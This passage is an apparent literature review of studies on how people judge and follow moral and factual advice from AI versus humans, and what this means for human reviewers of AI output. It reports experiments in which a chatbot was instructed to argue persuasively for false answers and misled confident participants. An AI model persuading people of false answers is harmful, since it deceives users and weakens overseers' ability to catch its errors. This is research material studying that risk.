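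*The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reports that Kneer and Viehoff found people holding AI to a less utilitarian standard than humans. In Kneer and Viehoff's scenarios about sharing scarce resources, people more often thought that an AI should choose fairness over maximum welfare than that a human should. For example, fairness might mean holding a lottery for a kidney, and maximum welfare would mean giving it to whoever would gain the most years of life. Kneer and Viehoff think such differences between the standards for AI and humans are unlikely to appear in standard trolley cases, where most people already favour saving the larger number. Chen and Xie also describe later work by Malle and colleagues that is consistent with this view. Across thirteen studies published in 2025, Malle and colleagues found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in trolley cases,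 the main difference being that they blame humans less for doing nothing.

People seem to predict that machines will be utilitarian, but there is no good evidence that they want them to be. If people want machines to decide differently from humans, they may want them to be fairer. Decisions about who gets a scarce resource are much closer to a reviewer's work than dilemmas about runaway trains are.

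### Does a more intelligent machine seem more moral?

People's standards for machines may also shift as machines improve. In nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett (2026, *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*) found that people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. In one study, 739 participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. For about half of them, the character began with very low intelligence and then became superhumanly intelligent, OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning and Tom through a pill. On a 7-point scale, the AI's perceived morality rose by about 1.1 points and Tom's by about 0.2.

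"Moral" could mean that the AI understands moral norms better or that it cares more about following them. Myers and Everett measured these separately in a study with 362 participants, who were told to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. Perceived moral competence rose by about 2.4 points for Tom and 2.5 for the AI. Perceived moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm, rose by 0.8 points for Tom and about 1.75 for the AI. Trust in the AI rose by about 2 points, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

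A more intelligent machine would probably know more about moral norms, but the inference that it would also be more motivated to follow them is more doubtful. According to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong have defended, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Myers and Everett accept that today's more capable AI systems tend to match human moral intuitions better. But they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, so people may be roughly right about current systems for the wrong reason.

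Part of the effect's size probably comes from starting with an AI of very low intelligence. Such an AI may be unable to tell help from harm, in which case it would be odd to describe it as motivated to help. In the final study, participants expected greater intelligence to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

This is a reason to doubt that reviewers will always be too strict on moral content. A reviewer who watches a system solve hard technical problems may start to assume that its values are good too, and check them less. However, the participants rated an imaginary AI from a short description, and nobody in these studies reviewed any output.

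### Do value forks ignore the people behind the machine?

Chen and Xie object that researchers studying value forks treat a machine's conduct as separate from the human choices that shaped it. A robot that diverts a train does so because engineers built it that way. Chen and Xie suggest that the fork might shrink or disappear if people kept this in mind. People might also judge the engineers differently from both the robot and a human in the robot's place.

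To test whether people hold machines to different moral standards, researchers gave 1,002 US adults the runaway mine train dilemma in four versions. Participants said whether it was permissible for the agent to divert the train and whether the agent should do it. In the last version, they said whether it was permissible for engineers to program a robot to divert the train and whether the engineers should do so.

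| Who participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with a mention of its engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The repairman and the robot did not differ reliably on either question, but approval was 8 to 13 percentage points lower for the versions with engineers than for the plain robot. Approval of the engineers was also about 8 points lower than approval of the repairman, but this evidence is weaker because both results were borderline significant (p = 0.050 and 0.058).

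The experiment shows that people can change their verdict on the same act by the same robot after a reminder that somebody programmed it, which makes it harder to measure a single standard that people apply to machines. It doesn't confirm that hidden engineers cause value forks, because there was no fork between the repairman and the robot to begin with, and mentioning the engineers opened a gap. A better test would use Kneer and Viehoff's resource scenarios, where a fork does exist, and see whether mentioning the designers reduces it.

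Chen and Xie suggest that the verdicts may be stricter because programming turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, and because people object to delegating such a decision to a machine at all. Participants' written explanations give some support to the second reason. When the text described a plain robot, 7.6% mainly argued that robots lack moral agency, compared with 12.4% when it mentioned the robot's engineers. But a language model sorted the explanations, and Chen and Xie present that analysis as tentative.

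They also found no sign that the effect depended on how much participants knew about AI, how often they used it or whether they had formal training in it. This weakly suggests that professional reviewers would respond similarly. But the sample came from the general public and included few experts, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between them and other participants.

### Is a double standard a mistake?

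People can reasonably trust a machine less than a human who gives the same advice if the label "machine" or "human" is evidence of how reliable the advisor is, or if something besides the quality of the advice matters. The two most plausible such factors are accountability and scale.

A human expert who recommends a disastrous operation can lose a licence or face a lawsuit. An AI can't be held to account in this way, though its maker might be. This could explain why Myers and Everett's participants put more blame on people who followed an AI, since no other person in the story could share the blame, but Myers and Everett did not test this explanation. An AI's lack of accountability is a reason to care who signs off on the decision, but it isn't evidence that the advice is wrong.

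Scale is a better reason for strictness. Suppose that 20 judges each decide 500 cases a year. If one judge has a mistaken view about who deserves tight release conditions, it affects 500 people. If all 20 follow a system built on the same mistaken view, it affects 10,000. It is therefore sensible to demand more of the system than of any one judge, even when both give the same answer about a particular defendant. However, this argument applies to any uniform rule, with or without a machine. The Calaveras release matrix, for example, would apply one view to every defendant even if clerks looked up the levels by hand.

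Some of the evidence looks more like bias. A drawing of a mechanical robot or the phrase "toward the single miner" doesn't change who is accountable or how many people a decision affects. If such details still change how people judge a machine, accountability and scale can't be the whole explanation, but the experiments that suggest this are too unstable to settle the matter. A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would compare engineers who program robots to divert trains with a manager who orders every human repairman to do the same. If scale is what bothers people, they should judge the manager as strictly as the engineers.

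How reviewers should treat AI recommendations depends on which explanation is right. If the double standard is a bias, a judge who rejects a chatbot's sound recommendation but would accept the same words from a colleague is making a mistake. If the worry is accountability, a judge can largely resolve it by examining the case and signing the order, because a person then answers for the decision. Any extra strictness towards the AI would need another reason.

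If people are worried about the scale of AI decisions, the reviewer has to ask whether the same answer would be acceptable in every similar case. Examining one case more closely won't help much with that, so the question is easier for an auditor with a large sample than for a judge with one file.

Chen and Xie found that people gave different answers to "should the robot do this?" and "should engineers program a robot to do this?" Approving one output is closer to the first question, and approving a system for general use is closer to the second. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about the same output because they were answering different questions. An organisation would have to tell them which one to answer before it could count either verdict as a mistake.

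## Do people follow machine moral advice they say they distrust?

In experiments, people mostly follow a machine's moral advice even though they rate the machine as less trustworthy than a human. Their moral judgements shift towards its advice nearly as much as towards the same advice from a human. This counts against the idea that reviewers are too strict on moral content.

The most thorough evidence comes from three studies in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026). The studies used everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others instead of trolley problems. In one conflict, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online.

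### Does it matter who gives the advice?

In Study 1, 189 UK participants read six of these dilemmas. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice, written by GPT-4o, favouring either the selfish or the altruistic option. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who has a PhD in philosophy. They then rated what should be done on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

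Participants read advice attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher. Those who read selfish advice gave more selfish answers than those who read altruistic advice, by about 13 points under one label and 15 under the other. The difference between these two gaps was well within chance. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100). They also rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, but only when the advice was altruistic.

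This is weaker evidence of equal influence than it looks. Based on the published statistics, the 95% interval for the difference between the labels runs from roughly 9 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so one advisor could have been considerably more persuasive than the other. The gap in perceived reliability was also small, and if ChatGPT's influence had been lower in proportion, 189 people would have been too few to detect the difference.

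*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 1,269 online participants considered the footbridge dilemma. They first read advice for or against pushing the man, which came either from ChatGPT or from an unnamed "moral advisor". Some of the advice included an argument, and the rest was only a recommendation. The table shows how many participants then said that pushing was right.

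| Advisor | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

These effects are very large for a few sentences of advice. They are probably somewhat inflated, because Krügel and colleagues excluded participants who couldn't correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. People who hadn't taken in the advice were unlikely to follow it.

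Krügel and colleagues found no significant difference between the advisors, but they tested advice for and against pushing separately. Combining the two suggests a small difference. The direction of the advice changed the share of people who approved of pushing by about 58 percentage points when the moral advisor gave it and by about 48 when ChatGPT did. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, this difference is borderline statistically significant. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, their 2023 paper, reported a similar pattern, with gaps of 55 points for the moral advisor and 38 for ChatGPT. People may therefore discount ChatGPT's advice a little, but it still has a large effect on their judgement.

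The advice in both experiments was almost no evidence of what is right. When Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question in slightly different words in December 2022, it sometimes recommended sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes advised against it. Each participant saw only one answer, so they could not have noticed the inconsistency. In *Zombies in the Loop?* (2022), the same researchers had already reported that people trust untrustworthy AI advisors on ethical decisions. The advice in that study came without arguments, and it influenced participants about as much as advice from a human did.

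Some evidence points the other way. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants read advice that they believed came either from ChatGPT or from another online worker. When they thought ChatGPT had written it, they rated the same advice as less effective and lower in quality, and were less inclined to recommend following it. But recommending advice is closer to rating it than to acting on it, and the advice was general. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, which covers societal and personal problems, reports the finding stated in its title.

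### Does a bad track record make people resist?

Landes and colleagues' second study is more convincing than their first, because it made participants think very badly of the machine. It had 490 participants and worked like this:

1. Participants judged a dilemma about either the laptop or a used car.
2. They asked a chatbot called AdviceAI two questions of their own, then read its advice on another problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot useful for some participants and useless for the rest. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant.
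3. Participants saw the original dilemma again, now with a recommendation from AdviceAI, and gave a second judgement. The recommendation was one of the sensible texts from Study 1, whichever chatbot they had met.

After asking two questions of their own, participants rated the quality of the useful chatbot's advice at 38 and the useless one's at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. Their judgements of the dilemma then moved by an average of 18.5 points out of 100, and the size of this shift did not reliably depend on whether the chatbot had been useful.

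The 18.5 points include movement away from the advice as well as towards it. The published statistical model also gives the net movement towards the advice, which averages about 13 points:

| AdviceAI's earlier advice | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6.2 | 17.6 |
| Useless | 11.5 | 17.6 |

If anything, the useless chatbot influenced people more than the useful one, though this difference could easily be chance. The two kinds of advice moved judgements about 24 points apart when they came from the useful chatbot, and its good record is unlikely to have contributed more than about 5 of those points. People can therefore trust one chatbot far more than another without relying on it much more.

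Shifts of this size may not be typical, since Landes and colleagues chose these two dilemmas partly because advice had worked well on them in Study 1. After participants read the sensible recommendation, their rating of the useless chatbot rose from −33 to about 0. They seem to have judged the chatbot by that answer and largely ignored its record.

Ignoring the record is reasonable if readers can tell good moral advice from bad by reading it. But if the advice can be wrong in ways that don't show, the record is one of the few warnings they have, and ignoring it is a mistake. Participants here had only three exchanges to learn this.

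### Are people deferring or weighing reasons?

Landes and colleagues distinguish two ways of being persuaded. People defer when they believe something because an advisor said it, as most people would if a physicist told them how many phases of matter there are. They weigh reasons when they judge the advisor's arguments for themselves. For example, if a friend points out that a heavy mountain bike is a poor choice for a flat, paved commute, you can see that this is true whatever you think of the friend's taste in bikes. People can also do both at once.

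Whether people weigh reasons or only defer to the machine matters to philosophers because only weighing reasons can improve a person's understanding of the moral question. It matters for oversight because an overseer who defers adds no independent check.

Study 3 was designed to separate the two. AdviceAI, which was now always useful beforehand, recommended the selfish option to 663 participants. It gave each participant good reasons, no reasons (only a neutral restatement of the dilemma), or absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent being sold cheaply.

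Landes and colleagues detected no difference in persuasiveness between advice with good reasons and advice with no reasons, although people who weigh reasons should find good ones more persuasive. Participants moved about 7 points towards the selfish option when they got no reasons and, judging by the published averages, about 10 points when they got good ones. When the reasons were absurd, they moved about 7 points away from it. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it, but there is strong evidence that absurd reasons made the advice less persuasive.

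They conclude that people go along with a recommendation if it seems good enough, and stop only when something looks obviously wrong. This would also explain why the useless chatbot's record didn't matter, since its final recommendation looked fine. A reviewer who worked this way would catch an obvious error like the sentient laptops but miss a plausible argument for a bad decision.

However, people may not be deferring to the advice, even though a bare recommendation works as well as a reasoned one. The bare recommendation was to sell the laptop for more money, followed by both prices again, so anyone could work out the argument for themselves. It may have nudged participants to take the selfish option more seriously. A better test would use dilemmas in which the reason for the recommendation isn't obvious from the facts.

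Participants mostly said that they would have given the same answer anyway, and they rejected the idea that AdviceAI's recommendation was in itself a reason to change it. These accounts don't settle whether they deferred to the AI, because people who deferred without noticing and people who thought it through for themselves would both say this.

In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, too, including an argument made no detectable difference to whether participants followed the advice, although they found advice with an argument more plausible. The researchers suggest that people take any advice as an easy way out of an unpleasant dilemma, and justify it to themselves afterwards. Among participants who followed advice that included an argument, those advised by ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than those advised by the moral advisor did (4.31 against 3.79 out of 6), even though the wording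 was the same. Krügel and colleagues cite this as evidence for their explanation, and think that people were making up for ChatGPT's lack of moral authority.

But this pattern could arise without any self-justification. If people follow advice only when the advisor's authority and the advice's plausibility together are enough to persuade them, then anyone who follows an advisor with little authority must have found the advice unusually plausible. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because the comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice.

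One experiment did find that reasons matter. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people in Russia judged 18 trolley-style dilemmas. The design follows Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant replied. Some participants heard six actors answer on a video call, some heard an AI give answers without reasons, and some heard an AI add a sentence or two of moral reasoning. A control group answered alone. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the AI gave an answer that went against common moral norms.

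Venerina and colleagues measured conformity on an index where lower scores mean more conformity. The score was 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without them, a significant difference. The human group's score was 1.12, not reliably different from the score for the AI with reasons.

Participants gave each answer aloud and also wrote it on a private form. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with less than 3% in either AI group. Participants seem to have gone along with the actors to avoid standing out, and to have felt no such pressure from the AI. So if the AI influenced them, it probably changed what they really thought.

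The evidence that giving reasons makes a difference is much weaker. The "AI" was a recorded robotic voice that a member of the research team controlled, and everyone heard the dilemmas in the same order. No group heard humans give reasons, so the AI that gave reasons can't be fairly compared with the actors. The index is also confusing. Venerina and colleagues describe it as the distance from the control group's answers, but the control group had nobody to conform to, so answers close to theirs would normally mean less influence. The paper also calls the scripted answers deontological, yet one of its sample explanations appeals to saving more lives. With these points unresolved, the experiment is a weak reason to doubt the two much larger ones in which arguments made no detectable difference.

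### Is the advice simply good?

People might follow a machine's moral advice because it is good, or at least reads well. Researchers can test this by hiding who wrote it.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act is or isn't wrong. The acts included robbing someone at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair. The other was one of the best collected from 68 undergraduates. The researchers didn't tell participants that a machine was involved, and only seven guessed.

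Participants judged GPT-4's passages to be more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, though not more compassionate. The preference was consistent but modest, with a median overall score of 1.4 in GPT-4's favour on a scale where 10 would mean preferring it every time. The same people later said they were fairly unwilling to ask an AI for moral advice, with an average willingness of 2.38 out of 5.

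Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should take such findings with a grain of salt. One reason to do so is that the ratings reflect readers' opinions of the advice, which can be wrong.

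*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes GPT-4's advantage to style. This is plausible, since the model's passages were about 25% longer than the students', and 70% of participants said the two differed in word choice.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, come closer to testing the idea. In dilemmas like the footbridge case, their participants agreed more with justifications from GPT-3.5-era models than with human ones. The researchers then had a model shorten one set of machine justifications and add typos, and found no preference for the rewritten versions. But the preference for that set hadn't been significant before the rewriting either, and neither length nor typos predicted whether people agreed with a text. Style may explain part of the machine's advantage, but there is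 little evidence that it explains all of it.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, instead matched the styles from the start by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's answers to imitate. They used 20 dilemmas published in his column after the model's release, so that it couldn't have seen his replies. Participants who rated one answer at a time found the two sources about equally useful. Those who saw both side by side chose GPT-4's answer 57% of the time.

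Their participants included 17 academics and members of the clergy with expertise in ethics. The experts who compared answers chose GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to distinguish this from an even split. This small sample provides no evidence that people with relevant training see faults in the machine's advice that others miss. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that Appiah himself attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". Advice close to the average view would please most readers but would be least helpful when that view is wrong.

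### What happens when people learn that a machine wrote it?

In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues measured how much the label matters. They divided 642 online participants into three groups and showed each person five of the dilemmas.

| What participants saw | What they chose | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | Which advisor they would prefer | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with labels | Which advice was more useful | 46.8% |
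| Both answers, without labels | Which advice was more useful | 53.7% |

The cleanest comparison is between the two groups that read the answers, because only the labels differed. The AI did about 7 percentage points worse when readers knew the source, which is a real but small bias against machine advice.

The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% is much larger and harder to interpret. Meincke and colleagues attribute it mainly to people seeing how good the advice was, but they acknowledge that the question also changed. Someone can prefer a human advisor and still think the machine's answer is more useful, so the jump could have happened without the advice changing anyone's attitude to machines.

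Garcia and colleagues also found a bias against machines. Their participants agreed less with justifications that they believed a machine had written, whoever the real author was. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so some participants may have disliked a justification first and then concluded that a machine had written it. Meincke and colleagues' labels avoid this problem, so their figure of 7 points is a better guide to the size of the bias.

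An overseer may also have to choose between a machine's verdict and a colleague's. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two experiments about an employee who refuses to help a selfish co-worker. Most people rate the refusal as neither good nor bad, so they have little opinion of their own to defend. In the first experiment, a human or AI manager judged the refusal, and participants accepted the human's and the AI's verdicts about equally.

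In the second experiment, participants saw two opposite verdicts side by side. They preferred the AI's verdict when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. When the AI condemned it and the human approved, they had no clear preference. The researchers suggest that a human who approves may seem to endorse revenge, while a machine seems to apply a rule, but they didn't measure this. One positive result among several comparisons could also be due to chance. Neither experiment found the general tendency to side with the human that we would expect if people were strict with machines on moral questions.

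### Moral decisions and moral influence

Bigman and Gray's participants objected to a machine making the decision. In the experiments on advice, participants always made the judgement themselves, and most let the machine influence it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that people resist handing moral decisions to machines more than they resist moral influence from them. This claim is narrower than a general aversion to machine morality. Bigman and Gray's Study 7 fits it, since most participants wanted the doctor to decide with the machine's advice.

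The claim comes from comparing separate studies. None of them asked people whether a machine may decide and then measured how much its advice influenced those same people. The stakes also differed, from an uncle's laptop to a child's life, and people might be more careful about advice when more depends on it. Krügel and colleagues' participants did follow ChatGPT's advice on a question of life and death, but the question was hypothetical.

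If the claim holds for professionals, a judge who would never let a chatbot set release conditions might still move towards Level 2 after reading the chatbot's argument for it. Reviewers would then be less strict on moral content than their stated views suggest, and possibly too lax. But moving a slider after reading advice is different from approving an output. Reviewers may go along with the machine if they see approval as taking advice, but refuse if they see it as letting the machine decide. None of these experiments asked anyone to approve or reject a machine's decision, so they can't show which is more common.

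## Do people trust machines too much on facts, and is morality the dividing line?

A chatbot can often persuade people to give up a correct factual answer, even one they were sure of. But people also make too little use of good machine advice and abandon accurate forecasting models after seeing them make mistakes, so they don't generally trust machines too much on facts. It is unclear whether morality itself makes people more resistant to machine advice, because the experiments on moral questions differ from those on factual questions in several other ways.

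### Why did the early experiments disagree?

In the first of Dietvorst and colleagues' five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past students had done, using information such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, some participants saw the model's results on 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten predictions or their own.

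The model did better than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90–97% larger in a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's results bet on it less often than those who hadn't. In three of the four studies that made the comparison, this was true even of participants who had watched the model beat the human. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered confidence in it every time, while seeing a human make larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one study.

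Some of this lost confidence was a sensible correction. In the larger airline study, people who had seen none of the model's results expected it to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and those who had seen some still expected about 15. It actually got 6. But people were choosing between the model and themselves, and they did even worse than the model. Among those who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, seeing its results had a real but fairly small effect, reducing the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%.

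Logg and colleagues found the opposite reaction when participants hadn't seen any mistakes. When people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, they gave the same advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. The weights were 0.37 and 0.21 for predicting a song's place in the charts, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predicting how much somebody would like a possible date. The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for decision researchers, to predict the dating result. On average, the academics expected people to give the human advice more weight.

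The two sets of results are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also preferred the model, or had no preference, if they hadn't seen it perform. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing any results, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant and 66% chose it over themselves. People seem to start out willing to rely on an algorithm and become less willing when they see it fail.

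This initial willingness isn't necessarily excessive. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 671 participants learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. The most accurate weights would have been about 0.5 for the person's advice and nearly 1 for the algorithm's. Participants gave them only 0.24 and 0.34, so they favoured the algorithm but still relied on it far too little.

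Professionals may use algorithmic advice even less. Logg and colleagues gave the same four tasks to 301 online participants and 70 people who worked in US national security. Three of the tasks were forecasts, such as whether the UK would formally start to leave the EU by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice came from an algorithm. Three events are too few to say much about accuracy, especially as the advice on one of them was badly wrong. The professionals' reluctance to take advice is better evidence, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if people who make judgements for a living trusted machines too much on facts. However, these professionals were forecasting in their own field,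 and many people who review AI output have to check facts outside theirs.

### Do people notice when a chatbot is always wrong?

The advice in those experiments was a number. Chatbots also argue for their answers, and Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what difference a chatbot's record makes when it does. Their first three experiments, with 671 psychology students at a US university, worked like this:

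1. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. Each question had two possible answers. One asked when a sourdough starter that doubles every day will be half the size it reaches on day 10. (The answer is day 9, not day 5.)
2. They discussed four of the questions with an advisor, in conversations of up to five minutes. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with instructions to argue for a particular answer. It was right all four times for some participants and wrong all four times for others. (The first two experiments also had an advisor that was right half the time.)
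3. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.
4. In a fifth conversation, the advisor argued against the participant's own answer, whatever that was. The researchers counted how many people switched.

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant was unsure about, and the advisor's answer was true about half the time. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the advisor always argued for a false answer. The table shows how many participants switched to the advisor's answer.

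| Fifth question | Feedback | Advisor had been right four times | Advisor had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the advisor's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so it isn't evidence that people prefer a bad advisor. But among people who had just heard four false arguments, nearly half gave up a correct answer after hearing a fifth, even though they had been almost certain of it.

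With feedback, people relied much less on the bad advisor, but they still didn't ignore it when they were unsure. The 61% in Experiment 1 is above the roughly 40% that Jones and colleagues would expect if people changed uncertain answers at random. When participants were sure of their answer, the bad advisor's 21% was not reliably above chance.

Feedback also made participants more vulnerable to a good advisor's first mistake. The good advisor in Experiment 3 was first wrong in the fifth conversation, when it misled 67% of the participants who knew it had been right before and 38% of those who didn't. By a rough calculation, chance is unlikely to explain this difference. Someone who reviews a system that is right 99% of the time is in a similar position, although they would see its good record over months rather than half an hour.

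Participants noticed some of the errors. In Experiment 3's earlier conversations without feedback, when the advisor disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But those who rejected false answers didn't go on to distrust the advisor. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

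Participants also sometimes followed advisors they had rated poorly. In Experiment 1, they gave the advisor that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, and 61% of them then took its advice. The same happened in the experiments on moral advice. The gap between stated trust and reliance therefore isn't limited to moral questions.

### Is this too much trust?

The questions were deliberately hard, and participants got only 49% of them right before receiving advice. Even when they were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time. Because they did no better than chance, they had good reason to listen to a chatbot. GPT-4.5 could have answered the questions correctly, but the researchers had instructed it to mislead. In ordinary use, deferring to it would probably have served participants well. Participants also had no financial incentive to answer correctly, so they may not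 have tried very hard.

The experiments are therefore better evidence that people can't tell a reliable chatbot from an unreliable one without outside help than that people rely on chatbots too much in general. Either way, this matters for oversight, because a reviewer who never learns which approved outputs were wrong is in the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

The chatbot's arguments seem to account for much of its influence. In another part of Experiment 3, participants saw only one sentence from "the LLM Assistant", stating which answer was correct. It changed 17% of answers, compared with 42% for a conversation. If people trusted anything an AI told them, the single sentence should have changed many more answers. The lack of an argument may also explain why Logg and colleagues' participants, who also received only an answer, relied on the algorithm too little.

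Whether a machine argues for its answers could also help explain why feedback had such different effects in the two lines of research. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants gave up on a good model after it made ordinary mistakes, while many of Jones and colleagues' participants followed a chatbot that had been wrong four times out of four. The model gave its forecasts without arguments, whereas the chatbot gave a new argument each time, and people may have judged the argument instead of the chatbot's record. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same forecasts with and without an argument.

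In Experiment 4, people ended up agreeing with an AI advisor in 83% of conversations and with a human one in 65%. This doesn't show that people trust machines more than humans on facts, because participants read only that they were talking to "an advisor". The human advisors were other online participants, whom the researchers had told to argue for a randomly assigned answer to a question they often didn't understand. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. When they argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5.

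About half of the people who talked to a human thought they were talking to an AI. In the fifth conversation, the human advisor persuaded 51% of those who thought it was an AI and 47% of those who didn't, which is not a reliable difference. This comparison is weak because people formed these beliefs themselves, but it suggests that GPT-5 was more persuasive because it argued better.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) provides more direct evidence of overtrust, because it compares people's confidence in a model's answers with how often the answers were right. The measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and take the average, giving larger groups more weight:

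$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N} \times \left| \text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g \right|$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of answers in group $g$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose someone is 90% sure of each of 60 answers from a model and 60% sure of each of another 40. If 42 of the 60 are right (70%) and 24 of the 40 are right (60%), the error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12. A perfectly calibrated person would score 0.

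After people read a model's standard explanations, their confidence in its answers had a much larger calibration error than the model's own confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the model's accuracy. The explanations didn't help them tell which answers were likely to be correct. Nobody had told these models to deceive, so the study is probably closer to ordinary use than Jones and colleagues' experiments are. But it measured what people believed about the answers, and someone can overestimate a model and still check its work. The size of the error also depends on the model. If models become more accurate and people's confidence stays the same, their overconfidence will shrink.

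### Do people resist machines on moral questions or on subjective ones?

If people rely on machines more readily for facts than for morals, it may be because moral questions seem subjective. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found that people trust and rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. Their evidence comes from four online studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. In *Let the Machine Decide*, a shorter account of the research, they explain that consumers often expect algorithms to do worse at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion.

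Most moral questions would count as subjective, but so would choosing a joke or a date. If Castelo and colleagues are right, people's resistance to machines making moral judgements is part of a wider resistance to machines doing subjective tasks, and it should weaken when a moral question looks like a matter of measurement.

Researchers found that people's sense of how objective a task is can change. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Boston University's summary of the research, describes a test with two Facebook adverts for dating advice from an algorithm. People were more likely to click on the one that said objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date. Nobody has shown that this works on a judge, but it is a reason to worry about the Calaveras release matrix, where the value judgement "Level 2" appears beside two percentages and could easily be mistaken for a third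 measurement.

Logg and colleagues' dating experiment seems to contradict this, because people gave the algorithm more weight on a question about romantic attraction, but they were predicting how somebody else would rate a date. That prediction can be right or wrong, unlike the other person's taste, so participants may have seen the task as more objective than it sounds. The wording of a question may therefore matter more than its topic. People might use a machine's answer to "Would most people think this is unfair?", which is a prediction, quite differently from its answer to "Is this unfair?", which is a moral judgement.

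### What do the meta-analyses find?

Two large meta-analyses from 2025 pool the results of earlier experiments. Both measure preferences in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where positive numbers mean people favoured the AI and negative numbers mean they favoured the human.

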